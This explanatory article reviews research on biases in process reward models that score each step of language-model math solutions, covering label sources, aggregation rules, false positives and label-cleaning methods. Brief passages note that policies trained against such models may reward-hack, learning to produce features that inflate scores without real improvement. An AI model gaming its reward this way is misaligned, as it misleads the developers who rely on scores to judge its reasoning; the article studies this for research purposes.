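# Hidden biases in process reward models and their effect on step-level supervision of language-model reasoning

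## What is a process reward model, and what counts as a bias in one?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution produced by a language model. It takes the question and the solution so far, and returns a number meant to reflect whether the latest step is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) returns one number for the whole response, usually an estimate of whether the final answer is right. Developers use both kinds of score to choose among answers, to steer a search, and to train the language model that writes the solutions (the policy, in reinforcement learning terms). If the scores are systematically wrong, the error affects which answers are chosen and what the policy learns.

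### A right answer with a wrong step

The difference between the two models shows up best on a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study of grade-school word problems, give an example. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The policy's solution, slightly tidied, runs:

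1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so that is 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so that is 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. Final answer: 12.

The answer, twelve, and the multiplication are both correct, but the reason step 2 gives for multiplying is nonsense. An ORM learns from labels based on whether the final answer matches the known one, so this solution is labelled "correct" and a well-trained ORM should score it high. A PRM trained on human step labels should score step 1 high and step 2 low. Under this study's labelling rule, it should also score step 3 low, because a step is labelled correct only if it and all the steps before it are correct.

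Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right. The raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of these solutions when the policy was trained only on final answers, and in 11.4% when it was trained to imitate human-written solutions. But the raters often disagreed, so the first figure ranges from 7.9% if both had to object to 31.7% if one objection was enough.

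### Where process supervision came from

People had already discussed giving feedback on each step, in blog posts and informally, before Uesato and colleagues compared it with feedback on outcomes. *LeanPRM* (2026) credits their study as the first comprehensive comparison of the two. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. The team then used an ORM and a PRM, both built on a 70-billion-parameter language model, to choose among 96 sampled solutions to each problem. The error rates of the chosen answers were nearly the same, at 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM.

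That study also complicates the contrast above, because the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it had been trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

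Six months later, in May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They moved to MATH, a harder set of problems, and collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, which they released as PRM800K. Picking the solution that the PRM scored highest out of 1,860 samples per problem solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting (taking the most common final answer) at every sample size, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

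The two large reward models had learned from different data, so comparing them could not show whether process supervision was better than outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which came from the large PRM instead of humans. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision at every amount of data. They attributed the near-tie in 2022 to scale, because a small amount of step feedback gives similar results to a large amount of outcome feedback, and the gap grows as step labels are added.

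### How a step gets its score

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, write the PRM as a function of three things:

score of step t = r(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

where x is the question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the earlier steps and yₜ is the current one. Later steps play no part. The same sentence can deserve different scores in different places, since "so x = 4" may follow from one set of earlier steps and not from another.

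Most PRMs are language models with light modifications, and a common way to get a number out of one is to use its prediction of the next token. After each step the model assigns a raw score (a logit) to every token it could produce next. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, take the logits of two special tokens, "+" for correct and "−" for incorrect, and turn them into a score between 0 and 1:

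score = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

The score is 0.82 when l₊ = 2.0 and l₋ = 0.5, and also when l₊ = 5.0 and l₋ = 3.5, because it depends only on the gap between the two logits. Lightman and colleagues instead trained their PRM to predict one of three labels (positive, neutral or negative) and counted neutral as correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the token-predicting output layer with a small one that returns a number directly.

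### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from steps that already carry a label, and developers get those labels in three ways.

The oldest way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the correct final answer but no model solution, to avoid steering them towards one approach, and for most of the dataset labeling ended at the first negative step. These labels are expensive, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) cites the difficulty of scaling them up as a reason to automate.

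Monte Carlo labeling requires a known final answer but no human annotators. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a language model, called the completer, independently finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions per step and tried two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of completions that end correctly. The hard label is very lenient, since it is 1 if any completion ends correctly and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

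The third source is a judging model, a strong language model prompted to verify each step. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this.

### Discriminative and generative PRMs

The PRMs described so far are discriminative: they read text and output a number without writing anything in between. A generative PRM writes an analysis of the step before giving its verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys both designs. In the direct comparisons it covers, generative reward models typically did better than discriminative ones built on the same base model, especially for choosing among answers, but they take more compute to run because they produce much more text. Generative PRMs can learn from the same labels as discriminative ones. *StepWiser* (2025), for instance, uses step labels from Monte Carlo completions to train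 a judge that reasons in writing.

Terminology varies between papers. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses "generative" for PRMs that predict a single token for "no error", which would be discriminative under the survey's scheme.

### From step scores to one score

To compare whole responses, a developer has to combine each response's step scores into one number. The choice of method, called the aggregation rule, can change which response wins. Suppose response A has four steps with scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, and response B has three steps with scores 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70.

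| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.37 | B |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.72 | A |
| Sum | 3.10 | 2.15 | A |
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |

Response A has one doubtful step among three good ones. That step determines the outcome under the minimum and the product. The mean dilutes its effect, and the last-step rule leaves it out. In practice, the step doesn't count against A under the sum either, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total, and A has more steps.

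If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for that reason, and noted that it slightly penalises solutions with many steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, while five give 0.77. The choice made little difference in their test, where using the product solved 78.2% of problems and using the minimum score solved 77.6%. They used a very large PRM and human labels, so this result may not hold for a weaker PRM.

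### What the scores are for

In Best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to the same question, and the system keeps the one with the highest aggregated score. The policy does not change.

Guided search uses the scores earlier, on unfinished solutions. Uesato and colleagues used one version to produce training examples. In their version, the policy proposes 96 candidates for the next step, the system keeps the one the PRM scores highest, and the policy continues from there. Other versions keep several partial solutions at once. A wrong score does more harm here than in Best-of-N, at least in principle, because every later step builds on the chosen one.

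In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. The policy writes solutions, and an algorithm adjusts it to make highly rewarded text more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a procedure in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy then trains against that reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm that can do this training. It changes the policy in small, limited updates and usually relies on a second learned model to estimate the expected reward, so that it can tell whether a piece of text did better or worse than that. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average.

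Either algorithm can take its rewards from a PRM, from an ORM or from a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer against a known one (a verifiable reward). Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that an outcome reward is zero everywhere except at the end of the response, whereas a step-level reward arrives at the end of each step. This is the main attraction of PRMs for training, because it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which steps contributed to it (the credit assignment problem).

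The advantage of PRMs is less clear in practice. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs for selection and search at test time when reliable step scores are available. In reinforcement learning, outcome rewards can do better, and PRMs may suffer from severe reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that PRMs, as learned judges, reintroduce the vulnerability to gaming that rule-based checks had removed from outcome rewards.

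PRMs have spread despite this. *LeanPRM* uses one to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies step-level checking to laboratory protocols in biology. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a generative PRM for systems that look up documents as they reason, where a step can fail because the logic is bad or because the retrieved passage does not support it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still trains on a subset of the older PRM800K data. But nearly all measurements of PRM errors come from mathematics and from open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

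### Two kinds of mistake

To count a PRM's mistakes, we first choose a score threshold and accept every step that scores above it as correct. The PRM makes a mistake when it accepts an incorrect step or rejects a correct one. The counts in the table below are invented, but they follow the rates that Agrawal and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

| | PRM accepts | PRM rejects | Total |
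|---|---|---|---|
| Step is correct | 954 | 46 | 1,000 |
| Step is incorrect | 208 | 92 | 300 |

"Positive" means "judged correct." The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect steps that the PRM accepts, here 208 / 300, or 69%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct steps that it rejects, here 46 / 1,000, or about 5%. The PRM in the table judges 80% of all steps correctly, and this overall accuracy hides the high FPR because most of the steps are correct.

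Agrawal and colleagues call the tendency to score incorrect steps highly *overcredit*. They describe it as common to discriminative and generative PRMs, but their figures for two generative models are mixed. ThinkPRM-7B accepts 49% of incorrect steps. GenPRM-7B accepts only 26% and is more prone to the opposite error, rejecting 48% of correct steps.

Both rates also depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold can lower the FPR and raise the FNR, but it never does the reverse. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as a labeler in 2023, they treated a step as incorrect whenever the model gave the negative label a probability above 20%, because they had observed that it slightly favored positive labels.

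### When an error is a bias

A high FPR shows that a PRM makes many mistakes of one type, but not what causes them. Lightman and colleagues give a solution to a problem about two people, each with a bag of five coloured balls, who exchange one ball each. The solution counts five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour, and overlooks that the second person has two balls of the right colour to choose from. The PRM accepted the step. This single case doesn't show whether the PRM tends to accept plausible counting arguments or just got one step wrong.

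A bias is an error that recurs across many steps because they share some feature other than correctness. Repeating an error on the same text is not enough, since a discriminative PRM gives essentially the same score each time it runs on that text. Random errors scatter in both directions across different steps and tend to cancel out over many of them, but a bias does not cancel, and a policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers it.

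The cleanest way to find a bias is to change a feature of a solution step without changing whether the step is correct. Zheng and colleagues lengthened existing steps by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily, while keeping the meaning and logic the same. The longer versions consistently scored higher. Correctness can't explain the difference, but length may not be the only cause, since a wordy rewrite may also alter tone and phrasing.

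### Correct, or likely to end well?

Treating a PRM's score as a measure of correctness is only partly right for many PRMs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM proper, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer. Human annotators and judging models aim to label steps for correctness, but Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of success, so a PRM trained on them is in effect a value model. An ORM of the kind Uesato and colleagues trained is also in effect a value model when it scores a partial solution, because its label at every step is whether the final answer was right.

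A step can be wrong and still have a high value, as in the face-mask solution. After the claim about two days in a day, the solution has already arrived at 12, the correct answer, so nearly any completer would give 12 and the step's value is close to 1. On hard problems, a sound first step can have a value near 0 because the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

Zhang and colleagues found the same split when they compared PRMs trained on different labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The average F1 score, which is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and sound solutions, was 56.5 with human labels, 46.5 with labels from a judging model and 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels. In Best-of-8 selection, where only the final answer counts, the order reversed, with 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for the judging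 model's labels and 65.9% for Monte Carlo labels. The Best-of-8 differences are small, and the human labels covered fewer and different solutions, so the reversal is much weaker evidence than the gap on ProcessBench.

Whether a PRM's score counts as biased depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels that scores the "2 days in a day" step highly has correctly predicted the quantity it was trained to predict, but it has overcredited a wrong step if the standard is correctness. The score may be good enough for someone who only needs the final answer, but it will mislead a user who relies on it to certify the reasoning, and will do so on every solution of this kind.

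## Why do process reward models give credit to wrong steps?

A PRM learns its scores from labelled steps, and those labels can make the scores too high in two ways. The training data may contain many more correct steps than incorrect ones, or some incorrect steps may be labelled "correct". Agrawal and colleagues mainly blame the imbalance. The evidence that mislabelled steps inflate scores is stronger, at least where the labels come from Monte Carlo completions, but neither cause explains all of the excess credit.

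### Correct steps outnumber incorrect ones

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. One wrong step is enough to make a solution incorrect, so a ten-step solution that goes wrong only at the last step still supplies nine correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues give this as one reason why correct steps outnumber wrong ones. Their other reason, that correct solutions are easier to collect, doesn't fit PRM800K, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately sought incorrect solutions.

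After a small first phase, Lightman's team collected labels in ten rounds. In each round, they ranked sampled solutions with their latest PRM and gave labelers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions from these rounds were correct, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. But the share of correct steps rose from 58.6% to 74.1%, probably in part because labelers now stopped labeling after the first wrong step.

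The real imbalance between correct and incorrect steps may be larger than the 73.1% figure implies. If labelers stop at the first error, each solution has at most one step labelled incorrect. PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, so even allowing for the first phase, at most about 12% of the labels can be negative. Yet in the published figures, 26.9% of steps fall outside the "correct" group. The most likely explanation is that this group excludes "neutral" steps, which are sound but make no progress, and which Lightman and colleagues count as correct when they score solutions. In that case, nearly 90% of the labelled steps contain no error.

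Agrawal and colleagues compared the imbalance with how models judge steps on PRMBench, a benchmark that labels each step for correctness. In the table below, the last column is 100 minus the column before it.

| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Incorrect steps rejected (%) | FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 69.3 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
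| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 26.1 |

Four of the five models are better at accepting correct steps than at rejecting incorrect ones. GPT-4o, which is a general-purpose model and not a trained PRM, has the same tendency. GenPRM-7B has the opposite tendency, so not every model overcredits steps.

The 73.1% figure from PRM800K can't be the direct cause of the 69.3% in this table, because the main baseline, Qwen-PRM-7B, wasn't trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues, who released the model as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained it on filtered Monte Carlo labels. That data may well be lopsided too, since they also discarded every step after the first incorrect one, but the 73.1% figure doesn't measure it.

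### What a base rate does to a score

PRM training usually uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the correct label. Agrawal and colleagues write that this loss "amplifies" the bias in the data, but the mathematics of an ideal PRM doesn't support a word that strong.

On average, cross-entropy is lowest when the score of a step equals the share of correct steps among all the steps that look the same to the model. By Bayes' rule, that score has two parts:

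log-odds of "correct" = ln(0.731 / 0.269) + evidence from the step

The first term is the log-odds of the base rate, which is 1.0 here. The second is positive if steps like this one are more common among correct steps than incorrect ones, and negative if they are less common. When the evidence is neutral, the second term is zero, so the log-odds are 1.0 and the score is 0.73. The same PRM trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps would give 0.50. Cross-entropy training therefore carries the full imbalance into the scores. With a base rate of 88%, the first term would be 2.0 and the score for neutral evidence would be 0.88.

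Adding the base rate has little effect on a blatant mistake. If the evidence alone puts the log-odds at −3, the base rate raises them to −2 and the score goes from 0.05 to 0.12, still a clear rejection. The base rate matters when the PRM can't tell whether a step is correct, as with a plausible wrong step. To score below 0.5, a step has to look at least 2.7 times as typical of incorrect steps as of correct ones.

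A constant added to the log-odds is also easy to undo, because it raises the scores of all steps without changing their order. With its threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.73, the biased PRM would accept the same steps as a balanced PRM does at 0.50.

Adding the same amount to every step's log-odds can change the ranking of whole responses. Suppose a balanced PRM gives response A the step scores 0.90 and 0.30, and gives response B 0.50 and 0.50. Under the product rule, A scores higher, 0.27 to 0.25. Adding 1.0 to each log-odds changes the step scores to 0.96 and 0.54 for A, and 0.73 and 0.73 for B. B then scores higher, 0.53 to 0.52. Rankings by the minimum or last-step score can't flip this way, because each uses only one step score per response.

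A better argument that imbalance does lasting harm is that real PRMs learn from limited data, and one trained on few incorrect steps may learn little about what errors look like. It would then rank steps less accurately, and no choice of threshold could fix that.

### Balancing the labels barely helped

Plotting the false positive rate against the false negative rate at many thresholds can show whether a PRM's scores are only shifted by a constant or whether it also ranks steps poorly. If the only fault is a constant shift, a better-trained version will sit at a different point on the same curve. Agrawal and colleagues drew these curves for the Qwen PRM and for a version retrained with PRISM, their method of learning from pairs of correct and incorrect steps. The retrained model had the better trade-off across thresholds, so the original ranks some incorrect steps above correct ones and could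 have ranked them better. The curves don't show that imbalance caused this, because PRISM changed the loss, the data and the order of training all at once.

In another experiment, which is closer to a direct test, they fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on matched pairs of one correct and one incorrect step, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Although the labels were perfectly balanced, the FPR fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. It fell to 61.8% when they trained on the same data with a pairwise loss, which rewards the model for scoring the correct step in each pair above the incorrect one. With cross-entropy on a much larger balanced set of 132,000 pairs, the FPR was still 67.0%.

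On this evidence, imbalance accounts for about two of the 69 points. The real figure could be higher, because fine-tuning may not have undone the effect of the far larger dataset the PRM had already been trained on. Many of the incorrect steps in the 132,000 pairs were also just later steps from the same solution, moved earlier to a place where they didn't yet follow, and a PRM may learn little about ordinary mistakes from them. A fairer test would train two PRMs from the same starting point, one on balanced labels and one on imbalanced labels.

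The history of PRM800K also suggests that which incorrect steps are labelled matters more than how many. In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues found that labelling the most convincing wrong solutions improved the PRM, even though it made the data less balanced.

### When the label itself is wrong

The rule that produces Monte Carlo labels makes them likely to mark some incorrect steps as correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) popularised these labels as a way to train PRMs without human annotators. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Its PRM learns from hard labels, which count a step as correct if even one of the completer model's attempts to continue from that step reaches the correct answer.

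They used eight completions per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 270,000 to the harder MATH problems. They chose the hard label over the soft one for convenience, since it let them train the PRM as an ordinary language model that picks between two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". These names are accurate because the label measures a step's potential, not its correctness.

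Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time. It may fix the mistake, make a second mistake that cancels the first, or guess. The step is labeled good if at least one of eight completions succeeds, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A correct step in a hard problem has the same chance of a good label if the completer also succeeds from it 10% of the time, because the label depends only on whether the completions reach the right answer.

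The chance of a good label depends on the completer's success rate and on the number of tries:

| Completer's success rate from the step | 4 completions | 8 completions | 16 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

Drawing more samples makes the rule more lenient, whereas it normally makes an estimate more accurate. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these labels with the automatic ones. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions, but accuracy fell as the number of completions grew. They attributed the decline to false positives.

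The 86% figure overstates the quality of the dataset they went on to build. The check used a much larger completer than the 7-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data. It also used half as many completions and only the easier of the two problem sets. Because it covered only 160 steps, the figure could be off by about five points either way.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later found much lower agreement. It applied the any-success rule with seven completers, and the resulting labels matched the human labels in PRM800K between 61.0% and 66.5% of the time. Larger completers did no better. A 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%. Agreement was probably lower than 86% because the problems were harder and because most wrong solutions in PRM800K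 were included because an earlier PRM had rated them highly.

The only comparable figure from outside mathematics is lower. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), a study of writing software tests, reports that people corrected 46 of 450 step labels (10.2%). Its labelling rule is stricter, requiring half of the completions from a solution's first step to succeed. The reviewers also started from the existing labels and changed those they found inconsistent, which tends to find fewer errors than labelling from scratch.

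### The completer's ability leaks into the label

A Monte Carlo label depends on which model completes the solution, even though the step's correctness does not. For example, a step might be labeled good if at least one of eight completions reaches the right answer. If a weak completer succeeds 2% of the time from some step and a strong one 30% of the time, the step gets a good label in 15% of cases with the weak completer and 94% with the strong one. A strong completer will reach the right answer from more wrong steps, and a weak one will fail to reach it from more correct steps.

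Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured where these errors fall. They ran four open models as completers on the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench, with eight completions per step. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch and defined its self-confidence on a question as its success rate. Then they compared the first step labelled as incorrect with the true first error.

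Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from questions on which the completer had low self-confidence, as one would expect if it couldn't finish a correct solution. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions the model usually got right, where it could repair a mistake. With a Llama model, they were spread more evenly. On high-confidence questions, most of the late labels missed the true error by only a few steps. Ding's team think the completer recovers from the first mistake, then fails as further mistakes accumulate.

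These errors do more damage than a base rate because they change how the PRM ranks steps. Cross-entropy training moves a step's score towards the fraction of similar steps that were labelled good. If a completer repairs a wrong step in an easy problem 30% of the time, such steps get a good label 94% of the time, so even a PRM that could recognise the mistake will learn to score it near 0.94. A correct step in a hard problem, with a 5% success rate, gets a good label only 34% of the time. The PRM therefore learns to score the wrong step above the correct one, and no threshold can accept the correct step while rejecting the wrong one. Comparing only responses to the same question avoids some of these ranking errors, but steps within one question also differ in how easily a completer can recover from them.

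Random noise would be less harmful. If labels flipped equally often in both directions, scores would shrink towards 0.5 and, with enough data, keep their order. But even that kind of noise slows learning. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies PRMs for problems with images, works out the cost in a simplified model. Suppose a step is correct with probability q, the PRM already gives it that score, and each label flips with probability η. The expected squared size of the push that one label gives to the PRM's parameters is then proportional to

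(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

For a step that is almost certainly correct (q = 0.99), clean labels give a value of 0.0099. If one label in ten is flipped, the value rises to 0.106, almost eleven times as large, and nearly all of it is noise. The same study finds that positive labels based on very few successful completions act like flipped labels, because those successes tend to be accidental, as when the model later corrects its own mistake.

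Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successful completions before labeling a step correct. On 3 million training examples, they raised the threshold in stages to seven of eight, and the results got worse at every stage. A stricter rule removes false positives but creates false negatives. If 30% of completions from a correct step succeed, the step is labeled correct 94% of the time when one success in eight is enough, but only 19% of the time when at least four are needed. The lenient rule may therefore do less harm when the completer often fails from correct steps.

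### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

In Zhang's comparison, PRMs trained on human labels had the highest average score on ProcessBench, followed by those trained on a judging model's labels and then those trained on Monte Carlo labels. Each kind of label also produced a different mix of errors. The table below covers the easiest and one of the hardest of the four problem sets. "Error found" is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first wrong step, and "sound accepted" is the share of fully correct solutions in which it found no error.

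| Training labels | GSM8K: error found (%) | GSM8K: sound accepted (%) | OlympiadBench: error found (%) | OlympiadBench: sound accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K, 264,000 samples) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| Judging model (860,000) | 44.0 | 99.0 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| Monte Carlo, Zhang's data (860,000) | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data (440,000) | 46.4 | 95.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 |

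The judging model's labels and Zhang's Monte Carlo labels cover the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes only from the labels. The PRM trained on the judging model's labels is lenient on every benchmark. On OlympiadBench, it accepts 97% of correct solutions but locates only a quarter of the errors.

The two Monte Carlo datasets label steps by the same rule, but the PRMs trained on them behave in nearly opposite ways on hard problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepts almost everything, so it clearly overcredits wrong steps. The one trained on Zhang's labels rejects 59% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. When it misses the error in a flawed solution, it may well have flagged an earlier, correct step instead. A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that a PRM overcredits wrong steps.

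The GSM8K results don't fit the explanation that completers repair mistakes. If strong completers correct wrong steps in easy problems, a PRM trained on their labels should be most lenient on GSM8K, but Zhang's Monte Carlo PRM found more errors there than any other PRM in the table. This may be partly because PRM800K covers only MATH problems, which puts the human-label PRM at a disadvantage on GSM8K.

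Labels from a judging model have received less scrutiny than Monte Carlo labels. *PRO-Step*, which trains a PRM for systems that look up documents, reports 84% agreement between the judge's labels and a manual audit of 50 solutions. In a second audit by a stronger model, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, the kind that matters most in mathematics. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, though, and the judge labeled them by whether they added useful information, which is a vaguer criterion than whether a piece of algebra is right.

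### PRMs that mostly score the final answer

A solution's last step usually states the answer, so the model that completes partial solutions has nothing left to add, and the step's Monte Carlo label only records whether the answer is right. A PRM trained on such labels learns to estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from each earlier step, but at the last step it learns to judge the answer itself.

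Zhang and colleagues recorded which step each PRM scored lowest, since the lowest score has the most influence when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. In four open PRMs (both stages of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance in an eight-step solution. These PRMs were ranking responses largely as an outcome reward model (ORM) would. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released gave the final step the lowest score much less often.

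Aggregation rules showed a similar pattern. Using the last step's score selected better answers than using the minimum or product of all the step scores for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse answers for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

The training labels may be enough to explain the drift, which Zhang's team attribute to developers tuning their PRMs for Best-of-N. The two EurusPRM models were trained on labels for whole responses and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B on Monte Carlo labels, so at least three of the four PRMs were trained on final answers from the start.

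The drift went unnoticed because best-of-N evaluation checks only whether the chosen answer is right. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to a hard problem, one that reaches the right answer through an invalid step and one that ends in a wrong answer. A PRM that detects the invalid step gives the first solution a lower score and may pick the second, which counts as a failure, but a PRM that misses the invalid step picks the first, which counts as a success.

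Zhang's team sampled responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, checked by hand the reasoning in some that had reached the right answer, and found errors in a substantial share. The share rose with the difficulty of the problems. They then took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a wrong step and measured how often each PRM identified the error. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels identified it in 3.8% of cases and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Of all the open PRMs they tested, only their own two exceeded 50%, at 53.9% and 58.1%.

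This is barely visible in the Best-of-8 results. The first of these PRMs selected the right answer 64.3% of the time and the second 64.9%, both below majority voting at 66.2%. The ORM that Zhang's team tested was also better at locating wrong steps than several of the PRMs. It had an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench, against 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, but it was about ten times as large, with 72 billion parameters.

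### Filtering and correcting the labels

Zhang and colleagues propose consensus filtering as a remedy. They label every solution twice, once with Monte Carlo completions and once with a judging model, and keep it only if both methods locate the first error at the same step. This kept only about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the filtered solutions clearly beat one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels.

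Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the full set of 3 million examples, but hard labels did much better after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million. Zhang's team argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step trains the PRM to score correct steps too low. Soft labels based on eight completions are also imprecise, with a typical error of about 18 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%.

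Ding and colleagues tried to clean the labels without the 72-billion-parameter judge that consensus filtering needs. They use the completer only on questions where its self-confidence, the rate at which it solves the question from scratch, is high. This avoids many of the errors caused by a weak completer. Wrong steps labeled correct tend to cluster in the two steps just before the apparent first error. For those two steps, they replace the hard label with a soft one, the share of completions that succeed divided by the completer's self-confidence. If 25% of completions succeed from a step and the completer solves the question 80% of the time from scratch, the label is 0.25 / 0.80, or 0.31, instead of the 1 it would get under the any-success rule.

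Xie and colleagues try to remove the credit that wrong steps get from self-correction. A 7-billion-parameter judge checks whether each successful completion reached the answer by explicitly revising the step under review. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. For example, if three of eight completions succeed, all by fixing the error, the step's label changes from 1 to 0. With the completer that benefited most, agreement with human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, and to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge. To handle correct steps from which a weak completer failed to reach the answer, they then train the PRM in rounds, replacing a label with the PRM's score whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. This relies on the PRM being right more often than the label when they conflict. If the PRM is confidently wrong about some kind of step, the replacement would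 add its bias to the training data.

All the PRMs in the next table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct or a closely related 7-billion-parameter model. F1 is the average over ProcessBench's four problem sets, and the last two columns are for OlympiadBench.

| Training labels | F1 | Error found (%) | Sound accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected (Xie) | 30.4 | 12.6 | 60.1 |
| Monte Carlo, corrected and refined (Xie) | 57.4 | 35.8 | 60.5 |
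| Monte Carlo, denoised (Ding) | 59.1 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| Human, PRM800K | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| Monte Carlo with consensus filtering (Zhang) | 73.5 | 55.7 | 85.5 |

Xie's figures are the best evidence that label errors cause PRMs to give credit to wrong steps, because the solutions stayed the same and only the treatment of the labels changed. The judge's corrections alone raised F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the rounds of retraining brought it to 57.4. On OlympiadBench, the PRM found nearly three times as many errors without rejecting more sound solutions.

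The rise from 19.9 to 59.1 that Ding's team highlights compares their PRM with the untrained base model prompted to act as a critic, so it doesn't measure the effect of denoising. Their PRM also rejects more than half of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. It matches human labels on F1, but its balance of errors is quite different.

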